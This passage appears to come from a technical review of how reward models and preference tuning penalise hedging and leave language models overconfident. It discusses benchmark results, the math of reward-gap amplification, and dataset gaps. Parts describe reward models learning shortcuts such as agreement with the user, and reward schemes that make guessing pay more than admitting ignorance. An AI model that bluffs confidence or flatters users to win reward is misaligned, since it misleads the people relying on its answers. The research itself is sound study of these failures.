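*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites these scores, especially the negative one, as a sign of bias against uncertainty in human preference data. The minus sign has no meaning by itself because only differences between scores matter. The plain and hedged openings differ by 5.9, which corresponds to a preference of more than 99% for the plain one. The audit found a preference of about 54.5% in the training data, which corresponds to a difference of 0.18. The average preference in the labels is therefore far too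 small to explain the scores by itself.

One likely reason is that the openings are unlike anything in the training data. A reward model learns from whole responses, so its score for a fragment that never names a city may be a poor guide to how it scores a hedge in a real answer. Fein and colleagues later tested the same OpenAssistant model on full answers and found a much weaker penalty.

Leng and colleagues attached numbers to real responses instead. They took the pairs in RewardBench, added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, and appended a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to the responses. They ran this on ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and on the implicit reward of a 7B model tuned with DPO. The four conditions were:

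| Condition | What the model compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | chosen and rejected response, no confidence stated | usually prefers the chosen response |
| Reversed confidence | chosen response with low confidence, rejected response with high confidence | prefers the rejected response much more often than before |
| Chosen response only | the same chosen response with high and with low confidence | consistently prefers high confidence |
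| Rejected response only | the same rejected response with high and with low confidence | consistently prefers high confidence |

By the standard of Fein and colleagues, a sound reward model should produce the third result, since a good answer warrants confidence. The fourth result is the faulty one, but the rejected response in a RewardBench pair may be only the worse of two acceptable answers, so high confidence in it isn't always misplaced. The second condition is the most worrying in practice, because the stated number often outweighs the quality of the response.

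Leng and colleagues also note that datasets for reward models generally lack prompts that ask for a confidence score. The models are therefore unlikely to have learned this preference from labels on such scores. It probably carries over from other text in which confidence and quality go together.

### The ordering test on newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose training data Liu and colleagues curated with the help of human fact-checking. The others were a Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI and the older OpenAssistant model. Each answer had a plain version, which began "The answer is", and a hedged version, which added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Because the answer stayed the same, any difference in score could come only from the wording.

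The first two numeric columns show how often a model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer, as a range over the four benchmarks. A sound model would score near 100%. The last two columns show the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't. "After" refers to a correction described below.

| Reward model | Prefers hedge on wrong answer, before | After | Accuracy lost to a hedge, before | After |
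|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 27–39% | 44–49% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 50–83% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 60–70% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 6–63% | 57–80% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 1–10% | 47–76% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Before the correction, models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged ones in nearly every result, violating the last step of the order. Fein and colleagues write that all the models had this preference, but their results show one exception. The AllenAI model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options.

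The penalty was often large enough to outweigh correctness. On grade-school mathematics, the Skywork model based on Llama scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one in only 26.5% of cases, despite careful curation and the highest accuracy of the five models on RewardBench 2. The OpenAssistant model had the smallest penalty, but it was also poor at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, and it did no better than chance in a related mathematics test.

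Most of the models also preferred the plain version of the correct answer about as often when they had ranked the answers incorrectly as when they had ranked them correctly. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the plain version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, and 98.6% when it had not. On PlausibleQA, however, the AllenAI model's rates were 84.6% and 23.5%, so a reward model can learn to penalize expressed uncertainty less on questions it gets wrong.

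These results show that the hedge itself affects the reward models' scores, but the audit of the datasets could not show the same for labellers. The tests covered only short answers and one kind of hedge, placed at the start. Reward models may respond differently to doubt about a single step in a long explanation.

### Removing the direction that encodes doubt

The correction that Fein and colleagues tried needs no retraining. Before a reward model computes its score, it represents the whole response as a long vector of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these vectors over many hedged answers and over the plain versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that roughly stands for "this answer is hedged". They then removed the part of each vector that points in this direction:

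new h = h − α (p · h) p

The dot product p · h measures how far the response lies along the direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. At α = 1, the correction removes all of it, and the final layer computes the score from what is left.

The correction nearly eliminated the average loss of accuracy from a hedge, as the table shows. The preference for hedged wrong answers over plain ones improved less. Many of the values are near 50%, which means that the reward model favors neither version, though it should favor the hedged one. The correction also weakened the preference for plain correct answers, which the order requires. On the mathematics questions that it ranked correctly, the Skywork model based on Llama had always preferred the plain version of the correct answer, but after the correction it did so only 60% of the time.

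Still, the preference that remained after the correction depended more on whether the reward model had ranked the answers correctly. All five models tended to prefer the plain version when they had, and on average most of them leaned towards the hedged version when they hadn't. One Skywork model, however, preferred the plain version in 61% of the mathematics questions whose answers it had ranked wrongly.

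Fein and colleagues also checked for side effects on RewardBench 2. Average accuracy stayed at 70.1% after the correction, although the OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. Where the original and corrected models disagreed about a response, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected models' choices as more uncertain. So the correction works on ordinary responses too, but the rating doesn't measure whether the uncertainty was warranted.

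A second test used stated confidence, as Leng and colleagues had. For each question, the team recorded whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first, and whether that answer scored highest with low, medium or high confidence appended. A reward model should favour high confidence when it recognises the right answer, so the two measures should be strongly correlated. The correlation ranged from 0.00 for the OpenAssistant model to 0.35 for the Skywork model based on Llama.

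The strength of the correction mattered a great deal. Removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama model. The Llama model's preference for high confidence evidently contained information about which answers were right, and the correction removed it along with the bias. Developers would have to tune α for each reward model on questions with known answers. Alternatively, they could train the reward model to match stated confidence with quality.

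### Language models as judges

Language models now label much of the data used to train reward models, including UltraFeedback and part of the Skywork data. If these models penalise hedging, their labels introduce that bias into the training data even if human labellers do not share it.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduces EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether LLM judges penalize expressed uncertainty. In its first part, a judge uses a reference answer to decide whether another answer is correct. When the researchers added hedges to correct answers written by GPT-4, the share that GPT-4o accepted fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, and the share that Llama-3-8B accepted fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo was the exception, with its acceptance rate rising slightly from 86.5% to 88.5%. Hedges barely affected people who did the same task, so these judges don't reproduce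 human verdicts even when a reference answer makes checking easy.

The second part is closer to preference labelling. The judge sees one correct and one incorrect response to an instruction and picks the correct one, in both orders to cancel any preference for a position. The accuracies below are for 823 such pairs. The last column converts the effect of a hedge on the correct response into a reward gap, by taking the difference between the log odds in the first two columns of numbers:

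| Judge | Both plain | Correct response hedged | Incorrect response hedged | Approximate penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 0.6 |

A hedge on the incorrect response makes the judges look more accurate, but only because it gives them another reason to reject that response. By a rough conversion that treats all pairs as equally difficult, a reward model trained on GPT-4o's choices would learn a penalty of about 0.6 for a hedge, three times the bonus in the 55% example. One trained on Llama-3-8B's choices would learn a penalty more than twice as large.

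All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the more capable ones showed a smaller penalty, so current models may do better. But capability alone does not guarantee this, since GPT-4o had the smallest penalty in this task and a large one in the first. Changing the judges' prompts reduced the penalty somewhat but did not eliminate it.

The same paper tested how far hedges can distort a comparison between language models. Llama-3-70B compared responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, and preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses without changing their content, that figure fell to 22.8%. In a preference dataset labelled this way, most of the stronger model's responses would be marked as rejected.

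## What the datasets leave out

A preference dataset can produce a reward model that penalises hedging even if every pair is labelled correctly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair. A dataset therefore needs pairs in which only one response hedges, for both right and wrong answers, to teach a reward model how to treat hedges.

### Features that never differ within a pair

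Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of features such as correctness, length and confident tone. The reward gap is then

gap = sum over features of weight × (value in chosen response − value in rejected response)

If both responses in every pair sound equally confident, the term for confidence is always zero. Its weight has no effect on the loss, so training leaves the weight at its initial value, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't change that.

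A real reward model computes its score from a vector that comes largely from pretraining, and in that vector a confident tone may overlap with other qualities, such as expertise. Training that raises the scores of expert-sounding answers can then also raise the scores of confident ones, even if no labeller ever compared a confident tone with a hedged one.

Two features may also differ only together. Imagine that every pair has one response that is correct and confident and one that is wrong and hedged, and that labellers choose the correct one 90% of the time. The weights for correctness and confidence have to add up to 2.2, but the labels don't determine how to divide the total:

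| Weight for correctness | Weight for confidence | Gap between a hedged correct answer and a confident wrong one | Probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | +2.2 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2.2 | −2.2 | 0.10 |

All three reward models fit the labels equally well and have an ECE of zero on test pairs of the same kind. Only a pair in which the hedged answer is correct would distinguish them. If both weights start at zero, ordinary training produces the model in the middle row, because the two weights receive identical updates.

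### Too few pairs

A contrast that occurs in only a few pairs gives a weak signal. Take 200 pairs that differ only in tone, and let labellers prefer the confident response in 55% of them. The best estimate of the bonus for confidence is 0.20, as before, but it has a standard error of

1 / √(200 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 0.14

The 95% interval for the bonus runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, so the true bonus could be more than twice the estimate, or labellers could slightly prefer the hedge. Labellers with no preference would produce a split this uneven in about 18% of such samples. With the same 55% share, the interval would exclude zero with about 390 pairs and narrow to ±0.05 with about 6,200. An ordinary reward model learns a single bonus, without an interval, and applies it to every response.

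Real datasets may not have many more pairs than this. If hedges and emphatic phrases were as common in HH-RLHF as in Zhou and colleagues' overall count (about 5% and 3% of responses) and occurred independently, only about 430 of the 160,800 training pairs would contain one hedged response and one emphatic one. Those pairs would also differ in content and length, so they would carry less information about tone than 430 pairs that differed only in tone.

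### Gaps in the public datasets

The datasets rarely contain stated confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues noted, so their labels don't determine how a reward model scores "confidence: 9" relative to "confidence: 3".

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) adapts the UltraFeedback method, which gives the models that write responses a guiding principle such as helpfulness or honesty. It omits one of the original principles, verbalized calibration, because the language model acting as judge might mark responses down for expressing doubt. This avoids some biased labels, but it also removes responses from which a reward model could have learned when doubt is appropriate. Some hedged responses probably remain, since a model told to be honest may still hedge.

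Preference datasets may also lack contrast between the two responses in a pair. Shen and colleagues measured the similarity of each pair with an embedding model and found many more near-identical pairs in HH-RLHF, whose responses come from closely related models, than in UltraFeedback. They then trained reward models only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and compared them with models trained on the same number of random pairs. The dissimilar pairs often gave the smallest model, which had 350 million parameters, higher accuracy, but made little difference for models with a billion or more.

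Filtering out pairs of similar responses can remove comparisons that calibration needs. If two responses differ only in that one includes "I'm not entirely sure, but", a developer who kept only dissimilar pairs would discard them, even though no other kind of pair isolates the effect of a hedge as well.

In another of Shen and colleagues' tests, composition mattered more than size: 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF produced a reward model that did better on RewardBench than one trained on 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The paper doesn't specify the task, but it was most likely safety, where PKU-SafeRLHF led at every sample size. HH-RLHF led on reasoning and UltraFeedback on chat. Larger samples raised accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset, but they often didn't improve the RewardBench score and sometimes lowered it. HH-RLHF has plenty of pairs about harmful requests, so a missing topic can't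 explain its weaker result on safety. Wrong labels or weak contrasts within those pairs may explain it.

Djuhera and colleagues used a language model to sort the prompts of four general datasets by task. Requests for information made up 37–51% of each dataset, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning typically made up 2–6% each. A category with 2% of UltraFeedback's 62,000 pairs has 1,240 pairs, but few of them may compare a hedged response with an unhedged one. If one response in twenty hedges, only about 120 pairs would do so, and the 95% interval for the bonus would extend about 0.36 on either side of the estimate.

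A dataset that leaves out unanswerable questions can mislead a reward model even if its labels are correct. Suppose labellers prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time, and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 80% of the time. If the dataset contains only questions that the other response answers correctly, the reward model learns to score "I don't know" 2.2 points lower (the log-odds of 90%). Given an unanswerable question and an invented answer that it can't recognise as false, it predicts a 90% chance that a labeller will prefer the invented answer to "I don't know", although only 20% of labellers would.

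The audits described so far reveal little about how common this is. Refusals for lack of ability played a part in 4% of the contested pairs that Zhang and colleagues classified, but that doesn't show how often an honest "I don't know" beat a wrong answer. Languages other than English have also had little attention. Zhou and colleagues searched for a list of English hedges, and Song and colleagues audited English chat. Djuhera and colleagues did label the language of each sample, but treated it as a low-impact property and left it out of their main comparison.

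### Reward models outside their training data

Leaving a topic out of a dataset doesn't mean that training leaves behaviour on that topic alone. Djuhera and colleagues tuned two language models with DPO on a dataset that contains only programming tasks:

| Benchmark | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.9 | 70.7 | 72.7 | 84.5 |
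| ARC-C (science questions) | 55.0 | 45.1 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 60.4 | 53.4 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 56.2 | 51.6 | 52.1 |

Both models improved at programming. Llama's scores on the three benchmarks unrelated to code also changed by seven to ten points, in both directions, while Qwen's barely changed. The effect of a gap therefore depends on the starting model as well as the dataset. These scores measure the accuracy of the tuned models, so they don't show whether calibration changed.

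*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes one way reward models fail on new data. If most chosen responses in a dataset agree with the user, for example, a reward model can fit the labels by rewarding agreement. It ranks responses well as long as agreement and quality go together, but its accuracy drops sharply when they don't. The paper calls features like agreement, length and tone "shortcuts".

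Their definition concerns accuracy, but shortcuts can also cause severe overconfidence. If the response that agrees with the user wins 90% of the training pairs, the reward model can learn a reward gap of 2.2 from agreement alone. On new pairs where agreement is unrelated to quality, it still gives the agreeing response a 0.9 probability of being better but is right only half the time, so its ECE rises from zero to 0.4. Test pairs from the original dataset would not show the problem.

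### Whether uncertainty estimates find the gaps

Some reward models estimate their own uncertainty, which should be high where the training data are sparse. Melikidze and colleagues do this with an ensemble of small networks that all take the same vector from a frozen language model as input. The average of their outputs is the score, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. Each network starts from different random weights, and an extra term in the loss keeps its weights close to those starting values, so the networks can still produce different scores where the labels don't determine the score. But the term weakens as data collection proceeds, and the networks can't produce different scores based on a distinction that the frozen model hardly represents.

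The team used these estimates for active selection, choosing which pairs to label instead of taking whatever pairs were at hand. For each prompt, 30 language models each wrote a response. The ensemble scored all 30, a selection rule picked two, and a large Qwen model judged which was better. The pipeline then retrained the ensemble before the next batch of prompts.

To compare the rules, the researchers trained a new reward model and a new DPO model on each finished dataset. The table shows the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tuned model's gain is an average over four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat:

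| Selection rule | Pair it picks | Gain of tuned model | Gain of reward model on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | the pair with the most uncertain preference | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | two responses that could each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | one that could be the best, one that could be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | the pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
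| DeltaQwen | always a large and a small Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

InfoMax selects by uncertainty alone, so it should do best if uncertainty is highest where the data has important gaps. It beat random selection by only 0.019 for the reward model, just under the 0.02 that the team treats as significant, and did worse than random selection for the tuned model. These results are only weak evidence against the uncertainty estimates, because InfoMax chooses among responses to fixed prompts and so can't add missing kinds of prompt, and RewardBench 2 doesn't specifically test hedges. A more direct test would remove every pair with a hedge from the training data and check whether the ensemble becomes less certain about pairs that differ only in a hedge.

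Melikidze and colleagues recommend DRTS and DeltaUCB, which look better for both purposes, but their advantage for reward models is doubtful. When the team repeated the experiments for these two rules with five random seeds, the average gains on RewardBench 2 were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as in the single run with random pairs. The gains for the tuned model held up much better, at 0.114 and 0.101.

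DeltaQwen is the clearest case of a harmful gap. Every pair contains responses from the same two models, and the larger model's response is always labeled as chosen, without a judge. Tuning on this data with DPO produced a good model, but training a reward model on it produced a poor one, which the team attributes to a lack of diversity. A reward model can use any habit of the larger model that the smaller one lacks as a shortcut. Some of the larger model's weaker responses are also labeled as chosen, so wrong labels may have contributed.

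The benchmarks in this comparison measure performance rather than calibration, so they do not show whether active selection makes a reward model's probabilities better or worse. Selection rules that favour large reward gaps could make them worse. Suppose labellers choose the better response 99% of the time when two responses are three grades apart, which corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6. A reward model that is trained only on such pairs, and spreads the gap evenly over the grades, assigns a gap of 1.5 to responses one grade apart, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. If labellers choose the better response only 60% of the time when responses are one grade apart, the model is overconfident by 0.22, and the dataset contains no close pairs to correct it.

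### Gaps that cleaning creates

An audit that compares each pair with similar ones can mistake a rare topic for an error. When a prompt has no close relatives in the dataset, its nearest neighbours are about something else, and a shift in probability may reflect the change of subject rather than a wrong label. Song and colleagues therefore built a safeguard into their audit of HH-RLHF. They count how many other pairs have a given pair among their 15 nearest neighbours, and compute

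uniqueness = 1 − count / 15

A pair is never deleted if its score is above 0.9, which means that at most one other pair lists it as a neighbour. This rule protects 2,409 pairs, or 1.5% of the training data. Only 39 of them were among the confirmed errors, so the rule keeps few known errors in the data.

The safeguard may also achieve little. In the version of the dataset where the team deleted every flagged pair without asking Gemini, it kept 146 pairs from deletion. Without it, the team would have deleted about 6% of the protected pairs, compared with 5.3% of the whole dataset, so the audit was hardly more likely to flag isolated prompts than ordinary ones. The safeguard's effect on the trained model is unknown because all the cleaned versions used it.

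The rule is also based only on prompts. Suppose a dataset has hundreds of questions about capital cities, and in five of them the labeller rightly preferred "I'm not sure" to a wrong answer. The prompts have many close neighbours, so the safeguard doesn't apply. The five labels contradict the labels around them, and the audit is designed to find such contradictions. An arbitrator that recognised the wrong answers could still keep the five labels, but automatic deletion would remove them.

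Gemini had found no wrong label in most of the flagged comparisons, so automatic deletion removed a lot of sound data in this case. The DPO model trained on the remaining data was slightly more accurate on the original test split than the one trained on all the data (68.79% against 68.45%), but its average loss was also slightly higher (0.577 against 0.575). Accuracy and loss can rise together when a model becomes more overconfident, but with only one run per version, differences this small may be due to chance. Contrasts that are rare in the training data are also rare in the test split, so losing them from the training data would barely affect either number.

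Filtering with a reward model carries a similar risk. Djuhera and colleagues selected pairs from five datasets for a new mixture, UltraMix, based on agreement with the reward model FsfairX, prompt quality and task category. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the best of the five, and they report that it covers tasks more evenly. But if FsfairX penalises hedges, as the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested do, the filter tends to discard pairs in which a hedged response rightly won, and a count of tasks won't reveal this loss.

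## From the reward model to the tuned model's confidence

In the earlier example, labellers chose the confident response 55% of the time, and the reward model learned a bonus of 0.20 for a confident tone. Tuning can amplify the effect of this bonus, turning a 55% preference into an 88% preference or a near certainty. The size of the increase depends on β, the strength of the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to its starting point.

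### How tuning amplifies a reward gap

PPO searches for the language model with the highest value of

average reward − β × average of ln(tuned probability / starting probability)

Both averages run over responses that the tuned model itself writes. To find the optimum, take two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and move a little probability from B to A. The move gains the reward gap r(A) − r(B). It costs β times the logarithm of the factor by which tuning has already raised the odds of A over B. At the optimum the gain equals the cost, which gives

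tuned odds = starting odds × e^(reward gap / β)

The ideal solution of DPO obeys the same formula. If the starting model is equally likely to give an answer in a confident and a hedged version, a bonus of 0.20 has these effects:

| β | Factor on the odds | Share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |
| 0.01 | about 500 million | practically 100% |

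At β = 1, the tuned model reproduces the labellers' split. A smaller β raises the labellers' odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the power is ten, so the tuned model reproduces the split that would remain if developers had kept only the comparisons on which ten labellers all agreed.

This makes the absence of a hedge less informative. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly and hedges on 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Its unhedged answers are then right 80% of the time. Tuning with the bonus at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of an unhedged answer by 7.4, whether the answer is right or wrong. The model now hedges on only 35% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones, and its unhedged answers are right 60% of the time. A hedge is now a stronger sign that an answer is wrong, since only 9% of hedged answers are right, but most wrong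 answers no longer have one.

Random label errors weaken the push toward confident answers because they shrink reward gaps. If 20% of the labels flip at random, the bonus falls from 0.20 to 0.12, and the share of confident answers at β = 0.1 rises to 77% instead of 88%. The push toward correct answers weakens as well. If 60% of labellers recognise the right answer, tuning multiplies its odds against an equally confident wrong one by 58 with clean labels and by 11 with 20% of them flipped. A developer disappointed by the smaller improvement may lower β, which restores much of the amplification because halving β has the same effect on the optimum as doubling every reward gap.

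Systematic errors do not shrink. On questions where labellers can't tell right answers from wrong ones, no value of β makes the right answer more likely, while the bonus for a confident tone still multiplies the odds of a confident answer by 7.4.

### Where real training departs from the formula

PPO usually stops well short of the optimum in the formula because developers run a limited number of updates and PPO restricts how far each update can move a probability.

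PPO also learns only from responses that the language model writes during training. If the starting model hedges once in 10,000 answers, a run with 20,000 responses contains about two hedged answers, so even very high scores for hedging would have little effect. A better reward model may therefore fail to restore hedging if the starting model has almost stopped doing it.

In theory each prompt has its own optimum, but the tuned model uses one set of weights for all prompts, so a habit rewarded on requests for advice can spread to exam questions that the reward model never scored. The reward gaps can also change as the tuned model moves away from the responses in the preference dataset, because the reward model is then scoring text unlike anything the labellers compared.

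DPO can miss the optimum in the other direction, by overshooting it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, base their explanation of overconfidence on the slope of the DPO loss. Let Δ be the amount by which tuning has raised the log odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. The slope with respect to Δ is

−β × σ(−βΔ)

This is negative for every finite Δ, so widening the gap always lowers the loss a little further.

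The gap keeps growing when a pair has a single label. Conflicting labels on the same comparison would stop this, but datasets rarely repeat a comparison, so a model that fits each pair separately usually has no opposing label to limit the gap.

Repeated training should therefore do more damage than a single pass, and it did when Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten epochs and tested it on 22,267 trivia questions. After one epoch, the model gave 1,630 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, hardly more than the 1,615 before training. The number peaked at 2,409 after eight epochs. Between the first epoch and the tenth, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The lower accuracy explains at most about a third of the rise in ECE. The experiment apparently used only 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which makes memorisation much easier than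 in a full-sized run.

### Overconfidence without wrong labels

The formula amplifies honest preferences in the same way as biased ones. For example, a reward model might correctly predict that 70% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B. If the language model starts with even odds between the two, tuning at β = 0.1 raises the odds of A to (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to one, which is a probability of 99.98%. If answers that 70% of labellers prefer are right 70% of the time, the tuned model's calibration error is 0.30, even though every label was honest and the reward model was perfectly calibrated.

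Developers want this for many uses. A user who asks one question is better served by the answer with the most support than by a random draw that returns the less popular answer three times in ten. The harm comes when someone treats the model's probability as its chance of being right.

A calibrated reward model therefore does not guarantee a calibrated language model, but its calibration still matters because tuning amplifies its mistakes. Doubling β cancels the error if all the reward gaps are twice as large as they should be, but no single β can correct gaps that are too large for medical questions and too small for recipes. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) uses calibration error to evaluate reward models and examines how reward models relate to the alignment of language models when people's preferences differ. Alignment there means fitting people's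 preferences, so even a strong link would not show that the tuned model's confidence matches its accuracy.

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence in tuned models to "preference collapse". They argue that after training on a pair, the language model typically favours the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than people do. If the model starts with even odds between the two responses, the formula predicts this whenever β is below 1. Their more speculative claim is that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

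Four models tuned with DPO or RLHF had ECEs from 0.142 to 0.201 on exam questions. These values are weak evidence of how common such high ECEs are, because the researchers chose the models for their poor calibration and left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, which was reasonably well calibrated. The results still fit a general sharpening of the models' confidence. Dividing each model's raw scores by a single number removed between 42% and 60% of its ECE, which would be unlikely if the errors had little in common from one question to the next.

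Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, attribute the sharpening to what each method optimises. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses, and its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples. PPO and a related method, GRPO, raise the probability of any response that scores even slightly better than expected. DPO's loss depends only on how much training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Their argument leaves out the β penalty, which should stop the sharpening at the optimum described above, although at β = 0.1 that optimum is already extreme.

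Their experiment supports only part of the argument. They gave Qwen3-4B further training on seven tasks, with the same data for each method. The last column shows the chance that a random correct answer receives higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative:

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | Correct ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
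| after GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| after DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered the ECE. Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy, which shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same. That could explain most of the drop, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points with GRPO while ECE fell by 2.8, and by 3.1 with DPO while ECE fell by 4.6. Xie and colleagues still say in their abstract that both methods made confidence less reliable, but only DPO's score in the last column got worse.

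The starting model's developer had also trained it with GRPO, so the experiment measures the effect of further reinforcement learning rather than the first round. The good result for supervised fine-tuning comes from a model that was trained on the test tasks, including judging its own answers.

Another cause of overconfidence doesn't involve preference data. Developers now often train language models using a program that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

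The amplification formula shows how strong this incentive is. If the model has a 20% chance of guessing right on questions of a certain kind, and can't tell which guesses will succeed, guessing yields 0.20 more reward on average than admitting ignorance. At β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds of guessing by 7.4, as much as the labellers' bonus for a confident tone. A reward for correctness alone also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't push the model to write "9 out of 10" instead of "3 out of 10", but it doesn't keep that confidence calibrated either.

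### Calibration before and after tuning

According to Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI was the first to observe, in its 2023 report on GPT-4, that a well-calibrated model had become poorly calibrated after RLHF. Zhou and colleagues found a matching change in the wording used by models of that period. When asked for a level of certainty, the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version used more emphatic phrases. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its pretrained and chat models.

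Newer measurements find the same loss of calibration, but its size varies a great deal. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models (models with pretraining only) with their tuned versions on the exam benchmark MMLU. They ran each tuned model both with the plain prompt that the base model received and with the usual chat format. These are the ECEs of the answer probabilities, computed over all four options of each question:

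| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The average ECE rose by 0.158, or by 0.131 without the chat format. Accuracy also rose, so the increase in ECE didn't come from more wrong answers. In all three families, the larger model lost less calibration than the smaller one. However, the largest model has only 70 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and the trend may not continue in larger models.

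Verbalized confidence was also less well calibrated in the tuned models, though it was already poor in the base models. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in the chat format. The tuned models also stated a confidence 18 percentage points higher, on average, when the prompt presented an answer as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The defects described so far don't obviously explain that difference, since the content of the answer is the same in both cases.

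These comparisons treat everything between the base model and the finished one as a single step. Huang and colleagues separated the stages with Tülu 3, a family based on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the model after each stage. They defined a model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of its answer tokens, and counted the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last column follows from the other two:

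| Stage of Tülu 3 | Confident and wrong | Confident and right | Accuracy of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 0.28% | 6.49% | 96% |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 1.16% | 13.25% | 92% |
| after DPO | 2.79% | 21.29% | 88% |
| after correctness-only rewards | 3.83% | 24.62% | 87% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became almost 14 times as common. This figure alone overstates the loss of calibration, because confident correct answers also became nearly four times as common. Answers with a confidence above 0.95 were right 96% of the time at the beginning and 87% at the end. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this accuracy by about four percentage points, DPO by three and a half, and the correctness-only rewards by two. Most of the decline in this model family therefore came from stages that used no preference pairs.

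The paper's numbers need some caution because its tables are inconsistent. They list 23, 38 or 63 confident errors for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and they differ on whether tuning made several models more or less accurate on the trivia questions. All three counts are far below the 621 after DPO, so confident errors clearly increased.

The developers of a second family, Zephyr, used DPO on UltraFeedback. Confident answers were right 94% of the time for the Mistral base model and 83% of the time for Zephyr. However, Zephyr's answers were about 30 to 40 tokens long, while the base model's were about three, so Zephyr's confidence is averaged over many words unrelated to the fact in question.

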